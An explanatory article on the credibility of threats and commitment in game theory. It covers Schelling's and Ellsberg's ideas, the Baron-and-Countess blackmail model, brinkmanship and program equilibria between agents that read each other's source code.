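# Precommitment and the credibility of threats against agents that can read source code

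## Threats, promises and what makes them believable

The credibility of threats is studied in the philosophy of rational choice and in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. People make threats to change what someone else does, but carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, and by then the threat has already failed. A target who sees this has little reason to give in. Economists and strategists worked on this problem in the 1950s, with strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence in mind. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his own freedom of choice. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) reduced coercion to a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts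 or punishes. Later writers asked what changes if the target can inspect the procedure by which the threatener will decide.

For a threat to work, its target has to believe both that refusing will bring the harm and that complying will avert it. A shopkeeper who expects racketeers to burn down his shop whether or not he pays them, for example, has no reason to pay.

### Who bears the cost, and when

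A threat is a declared policy of harming someone who refuses a demand, where carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. A promise is a declared policy of doing something for someone, or sparing them something, which the promiser may later prefer not to carry out. In *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev distinguishes the two by noting that a threat burdens its maker if it fails, while a promise does so if it succeeds. Suppose the United States wants North Korea to dismantle its nuclear program. If it threatens to strike North Korean power plants, it has to act only if North Korea refuses. If it promises to build new ones, it has to pay for them only if North Korea agrees. In both cases, the United States would have to follow through after North Korea has chosen, when doing so can no longer influence that choice. This is why Slantchev regards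 the lack of any incentive to follow through as the biggest problem with both threats and promises.

A warning differs from a threat because the speaker only reports what will happen. In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller describes someone on a rope bridge who sees a friend step onto it and shouts that it will break. Like a threat, the shout may change what the friend does, but it does so by correcting the friend's beliefs about the situation, whereas a threatener tries to change the situation itself. Warnings can also concern the speaker's own conduct. A country that would want to fight back if attacked merely communicates its incentives, as Schelling puts it, when it announces that it will fight. He calls this a threat too, as do most people in ordinary talk, but he distinguishes it from announcing an act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, before the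 event or after. Only the second kind of announcement raises a problem of commitment, and it is what "threat" means in the narrow sense.

Most threats contain a promise, usually unspoken, that the threatener will spare a target who complies. This promise is called the assurance. A commitment, or precommitment, is a step someone takes beforehand that fixes what they will do later, even if they would then prefer not to do it. Schelling argues that threats and promises need different kinds of commitment, depending on who can cancel it. A threatener needs a commitment that the target can't cancel, since the target would gladly do so. A promiser can make the commitment directly to the beneficiary, who wants the promise kept. He points out that the legal privileges of corporations include the "right" to be sued, which is valuable because nobody would lend money to a firm they could not take to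 court. Both sides can lose when no such device exists. For example, a kidnapper may decide he wants to release a prisoner who would gladly swear to say nothing, but the two may find no way to make that oath binding.

The credibility of a threat or promise is the probability that the target reasonably assigns to its being carried out. A threat has two credibilities, one for the harm if the target refuses and one for the assurance that the harm will be withheld if the target complies.

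### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example. Armstrong credits the model to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who presented it at a workshop on decision theory. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. The Baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him, although the scandal would ruin him as well. Payment moves 10 units of utility (a numerical measure of how much someone values an outcome) from her to him. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she doesn't pay and he stays quiet, both stay at 0.

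| (Baron, Countess) | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| He stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

The Countess first chooses whether to pay or refuse. The Baron sees her choice and then reveals or stays silent. Since his choice can depend on hers, he has four possible tactics. With "blackmail" he reveals only if she has not paid. With "not-a-word" he never reveals, and with "blabbermouth" he always does. With the perverse "anti-blackmail" he reveals only if she has paid.

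Suppose first that nothing binds the Baron, and that both players know the numbers and act on them. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what the last player to move would choose, then take that choice as given when they analyze the decision before it. The Baron moves last. If the Countess has paid, silence gives him 10 and revelation −90. If she has refused, silence gives him 0 and revelation −100. He therefore stays silent in either case, and his threat is empty. The Countess can see this, and since paying would cost her 10 and refusing would cost her nothing, she refuses. He stays silent, and both end at 0.

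Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, does not lead to this conclusion. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. "Blackmail" paired with payment is an equilibrium. The Countess would lose 100 instead of 10 if she switched to refusing. The Baron already has his 10, and no other tactic would get him more from a Countess who pays. His plan for what to do if she refuses is ruinous, but he loses nothing by keeping it because she never refuses. "Not-a-word" paired with refusal is also an equilibrium and so, oddly, is "anti-blackmail" paired with refusal.

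Subgame perfection, a stricter test that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, removes the odd equilibria. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any given point, even one the players never reach. "Blackmail" fails because after a refusal the Baron would have to accept −100 when he could get 0. "Anti-blackmail" fails because after a payment he would have to accept −90 when he could get 10. Only "not-a-word" with refusal survives, as it did under backward induction. Schiller puts the same requirement in terms of belief, saying that among players who consider each other rational, a threat is credible only if carrying it out appears to be the threatener's best response to a refusal.

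So the Baron's prospects depend on whether he can do something beforehand, such as handing the letters to a third party, that takes the later choice away from him. If he can, and she knows it, he can collect 10. But she might still refuse. If the chance of that is r, his expected payoff from committing is 10(1 − r) − 100r, which is better than the 0 he gets without a threat only if r is below 1/11, or about 9%.

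### How much belief a demand requires

Real targets are rarely certain either way. The Countess may suspect that the Baron is vindictive, or that he has bound himself in some way she cannot see. Let p be the probability, as she judges it, that he reveals the affair if she refuses, and q the probability that he reveals it if she pays. Refusing then costs her 100p on average. Paying costs her 10 for certain plus 100q on average. She does better to pay if

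10 + 100q < 100p, that is, if p − q > 0.1.

The same steps work for any demand and any harm. A self-interested target complies when

demand < (p − q) × harm.

The right-hand side is the force of the threat, the limit below which a demand is worth meeting. The four tactics, if the Countess knows for certain which one she faces, fall at the corners of the scale:

| Baron's tactic | p | q | Force | Her best reply | Result (Baron, Countess) |
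|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: reveals only if unpaid | 1 | 0 | 100 | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Not-a-word: never reveals | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth: always reveals | 1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse | (−100, −100) |
| Anti-blackmail: reveals only if paid | 0 | 1 | −100 | Refuse | (0, 0) |

Only "blackmail" brings in money. The blabbermouth is as dangerous to the Countess as a blackmailer she refuses to pay, but he gets nothing because she cannot pay him to keep quiet.

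Between these extremes, the threat's force depends on the gap between the two probabilities. If the Countess puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.85, she thinks ruin is very likely, but the force is only 5, so she should refuse to pay 10. If she puts p at 0.3 and q at 0, she thinks he is probably bluffing, but she should still pay anything up to 30. A threat of large harm therefore needs very little credibility to secure a small payment, provided the assurance is good.

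Under the formula, a threatener can make up for weak credibility by naming a worse harm, as long as p − q holds steady. Schelling remarks that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes the target disbelieve it. He adds that the harm need not fall more heavily on the target than on the threatener; for example, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one. Armstrong has the Baron vow to burn his palace and boil himself in tar as well as reveal the affair, and observes that none of this matters to a Baron who can really commit himself, because he will never have to do it. If a threatener cannot commit himself, I would expect p to fall as the harm to himself grows, so the larger threat may well have less force than the smaller one.

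The Baron's assurance is credible without any commitment on his part. Once the Countess has paid, he would lose 100 by talking, so q is 0 and his only difficulty is with p. This depends on the payoffs. If he would instead gain 5 from the scandal, he would prefer to reveal after a refusal, and what he tells her beforehand would be a true warning. But he would also prefer to reveal after a payment, because he would get 15 by talking and 10 by staying silent. Both probabilities would then be 1 and the force would be 0. He could easily convince her that he will talk, but he would need a way to bind himself to silence if she pays.

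Sometimes a threat works only if the threatener also makes a promise. Schelling describes a game in which one player, East, wants the other, North, to cooperate. Without a commitment, East will exploit North if North cooperates and give way if he doesn't. A threat alone fails because North would rather be punished than cooperate and be exploited. East therefore has to commit both to not exploiting North if he cooperates and to punishing him if he doesn't, which in each case is the opposite of what East would otherwise do. Schelling calls this commitment both a promise and a threat.

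The formula assumes a single demand and a risk-neutral target, one who cares only about average losses. If the stakes are in money, a risk-averse target will pay more than the formula's limit when the assurance is certain but the threat is not, because refusing is then the gamble. If instead the threat is certain and the assurance is not, the gamble lies in paying, and the target will pay less. The formula also leaves out the risk that the blackmailer will return with the same letters, or that others will make demands of their own once they hear that the Countess pays.

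The formula also uses the same figure for the harm whether or not the target has paid, which is right for the Countess's reputation but not for every threat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000. If Bob pays and she presses the button anyway, he loses only his remaining $9,000, so he should pay if 1,000 + 9,000q is less than 10,000p. If q is 0.5, he should pay when p is above 0.55, slightly below the 0.6 that the simple formula gives. Alice has the same problem as the Baron, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

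### What it means to read source code

So far p and q have been guesses about another person's mind. A program's source code is the full text of the instructions that determine what it does with any input. Here, an agent reads another's source code if it has that text before it must choose and can work out what the other will do in each case, by following the instructions or running them. At the end of *The Blackmail Equation* Armstrong writes the Baron and the Countess as two short programs, each of which can consult the other's code. If the Countess's program does not already have the Baron's tactic, it runs his program to find out, treats the result as fixed, and picks whichever of paying and refusing leaves her better off. She learns what he would do after a refusal even if she never refuses, which she could not learn by watching a Baron whom everybody pays. p and q are each exactly 0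 or 1 unless his program draws a random number before acting, in which case they can lie anywhere in between. People have no literal source code, but someone whose dispositions (settled tendencies to act in certain ways) are plain to others is in much the same position, and the term "transparent agent" covers both.

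## Binding oneself in advance

If nothing binds the Baron, the Countess can ignore his threat, because she can work out that he would rather keep quiet than ruin himself. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his theory of bargaining to cases where each side can threaten the other. It avoids this difficulty by assuming that something compels a threatener to carry out his threat if the other side does not comply. Under that assumption p is 1 for every threat, and the theory can move on to which threats the players should choose, but the Baron still has to find something that will compel him.

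Schelling borrows the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law to explain how people bind themselves in practice. The doctrine concerns who was last able to prevent a collision, and a commitment leaves that chance to the other side. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realizes it, the other has to yield. Slantchev analyzes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in a similar way. An American attack on the missile sites would have left the Soviet Union to choose between fighting and a humiliating defeat. The naval blockade gave the Soviet Union a way to back down and left the next dangerous step to it.

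Slantchev also gives a numerical example of how losing an option can help a state. Two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each state escalates with a probability of 20% and gets −0.2 on average. But if one state destroys its own ability to back down before the other decides, the other gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it doesn't. It therefore backs down, and the state that committed itself gets 1.

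### Ellsberg's four techniques

In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg names four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear to be irrational. All four can raise p, but some also tend to raise q, which makes them less useful than they look.

Schelling's example of a man who visibly carries explosives illustrates irrevocable binding. He may deter attackers better if any assault will obviously set off the explosives than if he keeps some control over them. States can bind themselves with automatic systems, such as the trade rules Slantchev mentions, which impose tariffs without further debate when another country subsidizes its exports. But an automatic system can also go off by mistake. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers in the air that would head for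 Soviet targets in a crisis, and a communications failure could have started a war after the crisis was over. The fail-safe protocol therefore had the bombers wait at points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack.

False alarms raise q in the formula. Suppose the Baron builds a device that always releases the letters if the Countess refuses, but also releases them with probability f if she pays. The force of his threat is 100(1 − f), so a small f hardly affects her decision. It affects him much more, because his average payoff when she pays is 10 − 100f. If f is 0.05, he loses half of what he extracts to accidents, and if f is 0.1, he gains nothing.

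A forfeit leaves the choice open but changes what the threatener would want to do. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. At any higher price he would end up more than $1,000 worse off than if he walked away, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The Baron would need a bet that costs him more than 100 if the Countess refuses and he then stays silent. The bet must not penalize his silence after she has paid, or q will rise along with p.

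Making the victim unsure what would be rational is harder to do well. Suppose the Baron hints that he plans to emigrate and no longer cares what people say about him, and the Countess comes to think there is a 30% chance that he would enjoy the scandal. A Baron who enjoys it will talk whether or not she pays, so p and q are both 0.3 and the force is still 0. He needs her to suspect a motive that applies only after a refusal, such as having other victims to impress. Schelling points out that a union with many negotiations ahead can stake its bargaining reputation on a single one, while an employer who deals with no other union cannot. If the Countess cannot tell how many other people the Baron is blackmailing, she cannot be sure that silence would be his best reply to a refusal.

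Appearing irrational can make a threat more credible. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reports hearing that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them hard to threaten and their own threats more credible. Ellsberg, who gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, don't have to pretend.

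Schelling warns against treating irrationality as a single scale, since it can mean confused values, bad arithmetic or an inability to take in messages. The distinction matters for the Baron because, if he seems merely erratic, the Countess will expect him to talk even if she pays. He has to seem willing to ruin himself if she refuses, yet able to keep a bargain if she accepts.

### Delegating the threat

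A threatener can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling notes that a private citizen who wants to settle a car accident claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as effectively as an insurance company can, because the company has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. More generally, he suggests using an agent whose salary or business depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs.

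The choice of agent also affects q. If the Baron gives the letters to a newspaper editor who is eager to print them, p is close to 1, but the editor will still want to print them if the Countess pays. A lawyer whose livelihood depends on following clients' instructions exactly would serve him better.

Governments have considered similar arrangements with much higher stakes. Slantchev describes proposals to give West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, on the grounds that Germans could more credibly commit to using them against a Russian invasion than Americans could. An American president can also tell a foreign government that he would gladly accept its terms but that Congress would not. However, a leader used to totalitarian government may not believe that a legislature can constrain a president. Negotiations may then break down even though the president cannot improve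 the terms.

### When a commitment works

Each of these devices works only if the threatener uses it before the target chooses, the target learns of it, and nobody can undo it. The timing matters because a commitment influences the target only by changing what she expects. If the Countess has already refused for good, or has bound herself to refuse, a Baron who then binds himself only makes his own ruin certain.

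Slantchev illustrates the need for publicity with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that any nuclear explosion on its territory will trigger. Nobody has told the Americans about the device, so it adds nothing to deterrence but is just as dangerous. In practice, the target may also learn of a commitment only through hearsay or partial evidence, in which case p is below 1 even if the threatener is bound.

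Commitments that rest on contracts are often easier to undo than they look. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party will collect nothing if the buyer holds firm, so he gains by accepting. Schelling concludes that the bet has mostly shifted the negotiation from the buyer to the third party. He suggests betting with many people at once, so that tracking them all down would cost the seller too much.

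A commitment also needs a clear trigger. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent advances in steps, each too small to set off the threatened response. If the United States has vowed to fight an invasion of Western Europe, the Soviet Union might send military advisers to East Germany, then send some tanks to train the local army, and later close the road to West Berlin for an "exercise". The American troops in Europe were too few to win a land war, but an attacker could not get past them without a large and unmistakable assault. The deaths of so many Americans would also have made it very hard for the United States to stay out. The Countess might similarly pay 9 instead of 10 and ask whether the Baron really means to ruin them both over the difference.

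### The price of a threat that fails

A threatener who has bound himself completely must carry out his threat after every refusal, at a loss to himself. The Baron gains only if the chance of a refusal is below 1/11, so s, the probability that the Countess complies, must be above about 0.91. If one target in eight fails to comply, out of pride or because the message never reached her, he would have done better to make no threat.

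He can reduce this loss by threatening to reveal the affair with some probability instead of with certainty. The Countess should pay 10 whenever p − q is above 0.1, so he need only threaten to draw lots after a refusal and reveal the affair with a probability slightly above 0.1. If she believes this, she still does better to pay. He now loses only a little over 10 on average when she refuses, so he gains if s is above about 0.5.

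| Chance that he reveals after a refusal | Her average loss from refusing | s above which he gains | His average gain if s is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.83 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.67 | 8.5 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 0.52 | 8.95 |

The last column uses the same s in every row, which makes the small threats look more effective than they are. At 0.11 the Countess saves only 1 on average by paying, so a little doubt is enough to change her mind. If she thinks there is an even chance that the lottery is a bluff, her expected loss from refusing falls to 5.5 and she refuses. The Baron would have to announce a chance above 0.2 to make up for that doubt. Schelling notes that the more certain it is that a threatener will carry out his threat, the less likely he is to have to do so. The Baron therefore has to weigh losing less if she refuses against making her more likely to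 refuse.

The Baron can't inflict only part of the harm, so he uses a lottery to make it smaller in expectation. He wants the Countess to know the odds, although people usually associate randomizing with secrecy. *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) begins with games of pure conflict, where a player randomizes so that the opponent can't anticipate the next move.

A lottery still leaves a problem of commitment. After a refusal, the Baron would lose 11 on average by drawing lots at 0.11 and gain nothing, so he would rather not draw. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" addresses this with a risk that the threatener does not fully control. The Baron might tell the Countess that her letters are in an unlocked desk at his club, where a servant could find them any day, and that they will stay there until she pays. He never has to decide to ruin them both, but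 he could still lock the desk, and he will presumably want to if she refuses firmly enough.

### Running risks without a commitment

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) explain why he might leave the desk open. In their model, a strong state demands a stream of payments from a weak one, and a war would hurt both. Neither state can bind itself. If the strong state can choose only between peace and all-out war, it gets nothing, because the weak state knows the strong one will never start the war. Schwarz and Sonin give the strong state a third option, a visible act that starts a war with some fixed probability and otherwise changes nothing.

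This can change the result completely. In one equilibrium, the weak state pays as long as the strong state responds to every missed payment by risking war. If the strong state ever lets one pass, the weak state stops paying for good. The strong state therefore has a reason to risk war each time, because it would otherwise lose the income. This works only if it prefers a gamble between war and continued payments to peace without further payments. The payments can then approach the full amount that the weak state would lose in a war.

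In a simplified version, suppose the Baron can drop any number of public hints about the affair, each with a probability k of exposing it, and that a single payment of 10 from the Countess would settle the matter. After she refuses, a hint costs him 100k on average but lets him still collect 10 if the affair stays secret. The hint is worth dropping if 100k < 10(1 − k), or k < 1/11. The Countess does better to pay at once, since holding out for another round would risk exposure and leave her facing the same demand. The same argument supports any demand below 100, with a different limit on k.

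The supply of hints has to be unlimited. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times gets nothing. When he came to his last hint, he would have no future payments to protect, so he would not use it. The Countess would know this, so the second-to-last hint would be useless too, and so on back to the first.

Their historical example is close to the Baron's case. The Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London under Louis XV, held secret letters about French preparations to invade Britain. When his superiors told him to resign and come home, he demanded money and permission to stay. Publishing the letters would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, and the crown at first dismissed his demands. He then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints that more existed. The crown let him stay and gave him an allowance.

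The model shows that such blackmail is possible without any commitment, but not that it will succeed. It has many other equilibria. In one, the weak state never pays. In others, the strong state would lose its credibility if it stopped provoking incidents, so it provokes them regularly, though any of them might start a war. The model does not determine which equilibrium the players will expect. It also allows only one side to run risks deliberately. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) instead treats the Cuban missile crisis as a game of brinkmanship between two active sides.

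### Anger as a substitute for a device

McDermott and a co-author, writing about nuclear strategy, point out that emotions can introduce chance into crisis bargaining in ways that a theory of rational costs and benefits does not predict. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can also serve as a commitment device. Someone who is known to fly into a rage when robbed may take a thief to court even if the case costs more than the stolen goods, and thieves who know this will leave him alone. His temper protects him only if others can recognize it and it is hard to fake.

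Anger also has an advantage over several of Ellsberg's techniques. A refusal provokes it and a payment does not, so it can raise p without changing q.

*Credible Threats*, a working paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), describes a game in which one player can share or grab. If she shares, she gets $7 and the other player gets $13. If she grabs, he can either accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If he cares only about money, he will accept the $3, so she grabs. In standard theory, she still grabs even if he sends her a message beforehand saying "I will punish you".

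Dufwenberg and colleagues assume instead that people get angry when they end up with less than they expected. If he expected her to share, he expected $13. After she grabs, the most he can get is $3, so his frustration is 10. His utility is his own money minus θ × frustration × her money, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he feels no frustration and accepts.

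Making a threat can therefore make a player more willing to carry it out. If he threatens her and believes that she believes him, he expects her to share, so her grabbing would make him angry enough to punish her. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since a player who still expects her to grab after his threat will give way as before. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which only some participants could send messages, and asked players about their beliefs. They report that threats changed beliefs and expected payoffs, led to more costly punishment and deterred other players from grabbing.

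If the Baron's payoffs are in dollars and he expected to be paid, his frustration after a refusal is 10. Revealing the affair is then worth −100 + θ × 10 × 100 to him and silence is worth 0, so he reveals it only if θ is above 0.1. That threshold is more than five times the one in the laboratory game, mainly because punishing her costs him as much as it costs her. If she pays, he gets what he expected and has no reason to reveal the affair.

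### Extracting money with a promised reward

A committed threatener does not need to threaten punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a binding offer of the form "pay me a fee, or I will reward a player for choosing a certain action". The reward can go to the same person who is asked to pay the fee. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (2023), an outsider tells a player called Row to hand over 3 euros, or he will give Row 2 euros whenever Row plays Top.

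It seems odd that anyone would pay to avoid a gift. The reason is that the gift changes what the other player expects Row to do. Suppose, for illustration, that Row chooses between Top and Bottom while Column chooses between Left and Right, with these payoffs:

| (Row, Column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 6) | (9, 4) |
| Bottom | (4, 5) | (10, 10) |

Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does, so Row plays Bottom, Column plays Right, and each gets 10. An extra 2 for playing Top makes Top better for Row whatever Column does, so Column switches to Left and Row gets 3 + 2 = 5. Paying the fee of 3 leaves Row with 10 − 3 = 7, so Row pays.

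Ramírez and colleagues work out when such an offer succeeds in games with a single equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The reward must be large enough to create a new equilibrium and remove the old one, which in this example means more than 1. The new equilibrium must also be worse for the player who would pay the fee, even after counting any reward that player receives. The fee can be anything below that loss, which here is 10 − 5 = 5.

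The outsider has the same problem with p as the Baron, because once Row has declined, the outsider would rather keep his 2 euros. But a failed threat costs him much less. He gains on average if 3s exceeds 2(1 − s), so s only needs to exceed 0.4. Economists have mostly studied committed payments as a way to reach outcomes that are better for everyone. *Game Manipulators* and Ramírez and colleagues show that such payments can also be used for extortion. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds, in a related result about advice, that a player who can commit to payments may profit by steering others toward an outcome with less total welfare.

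Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts could supply the binding commitment, including for artificial agents that deal with people and with one another. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record, and makes payments automatically when its conditions are met. If the blockchain is public, the target can inspect the program before deciding whether to pay.

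## Letting the target read the program

Only the target reads a public smart contract, whereas both sides can read in a program game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code as input. The programs then output actions, which determine the payoffs. A player can submit a program that treats different opponents differently, and the opponent's program can take this into account before anyone acts.

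Economists first used this setting to ask whether rational players could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version below, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

| (Player 1, Player 2) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Defect | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. Binmore thought cooperation was irrational even with this exchange. But Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in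 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

To define it, suppose player 1 submits program A and player 2 submits program B. Write A(B) for the action that A outputs after reading B, and u1 and u2 for the players' payoffs in the original game. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program:

u1(A′(B), B(A′)) ≤ u1(A(B), B(A)) for every program A′, and

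u2(A(B′), B′(A)) ≤ u2(A(B), B(A)) for every program B′.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. It differs from a Nash equilibrium of the original game in that A′ appears twice in the first line. If player 1 switches to another program, player 2's program reads the new one and may act differently. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defecting can take the other's cooperation as given, but here the other's program may defect in response. If the programs randomize, u1 and u2 are average payoffs. The definition also needs a rule for programs that never finish running, such as excluding them or counting them as defecting.

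### Comparing text

The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz described compares the opponent's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. (A standard programming trick lets a program contain a full copy of its own text.) If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so two copies of it form a program equilibrium.

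But the test depends on how the other program is written, not on what it does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change its behavior, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

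### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both programs cooperate, though this outcome is much less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first, and that both searches should run out and both programs should defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

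The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. So a sound system can prove such a statement only for those X that it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect it to be able to do so for any X, including false ones.

Let X be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of X, then X is true, because each program would find in it a proof that its opponent cooperates. This reasoning uses only the text of the programs, so the formal system can carry it out too, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove X. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

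The theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument in four steps, using a sentence S that means "if someone verifies this sentence, the programs will cooperate".

1. Logicians have a method for constructing S.
2. If the programs can verify S, they can also verify that they will both cooperate, since S then implies it.
3. Verifying that they will both cooperate makes them cooperate. If someone verifies S, the programs therefore cooperate, which is exactly what S claims, so S is true.
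4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a verification of S, so the programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It sounds friendlier than FairBot, which defects by default, but two copies of it defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Because a real program cannot search forever, Critch proves a version of the theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain number of characters, and shows that two such programs also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Checking every possible text would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first, and would finish almost at once if it began with the right one. In 2022 they still listed getting two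 such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected it to be possible.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The target of a threat similarly has to establish both that the threatener will spare those who comply and that it will harm those who don't.

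### Simulating the other program

A program can also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in 2019. His program has a small probability ε of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own source code as the input, and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. At each step there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without running the other, which ends the chain, and each earlier run then copies that move. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at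 most 2/3.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other, even though his program runs its opponent and FairBot proves things about it. Both also cooperate with PrudentBot, after a small change that lets PrudentBot tolerate an opponent that sometimes cooperates with a defector. The text-matching program cooperates with none of them. Simulation also has a practical advantage over proof, because a program can run a large neural network even if nobody can prove anything about what the network will do (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

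With three or more players, simulation can fail to show whom to punish. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. To deter player 2 from defecting, player 1 has to take 3 from player 2 and player 3 has to defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1's program simulates player 2's program and it defects, that result doesn't show whether player 2 is defecting unprovoked or punishing player 3 for doing so.

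Running both other programs at every step would reveal more, but each run could start two more, and the number of runs might grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list fixes how deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so every chain of simulations ends. The programs can then detect the order in which the others acted and punish the right player. Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that text-matching programs can.

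### The Baron's threat as a program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that punishes defection does what its owner would want anyway, because defecting is the better reply to a defector. The Baron's program has to do something that he would regret. It can be very short:

```
Baron(countess):
    if countess(Baron) = "pay":
        return "stay silent"
    else:
        return "reveal"
```

The program runs the Countess's program on his own source code and responds to the result. Her program could begin by running his on her source code, but neither would then finish. She can avoid this by testing his program on two trivial ones, AlwaysPay and AlwaysRefuse, which ignore their input:

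```
Countess(baron):
    if baron(AlwaysPay) = "stay silent"
       and baron(AlwaysRefuse) = "reveal":
        return "pay"
    else:
        return "refuse"
```

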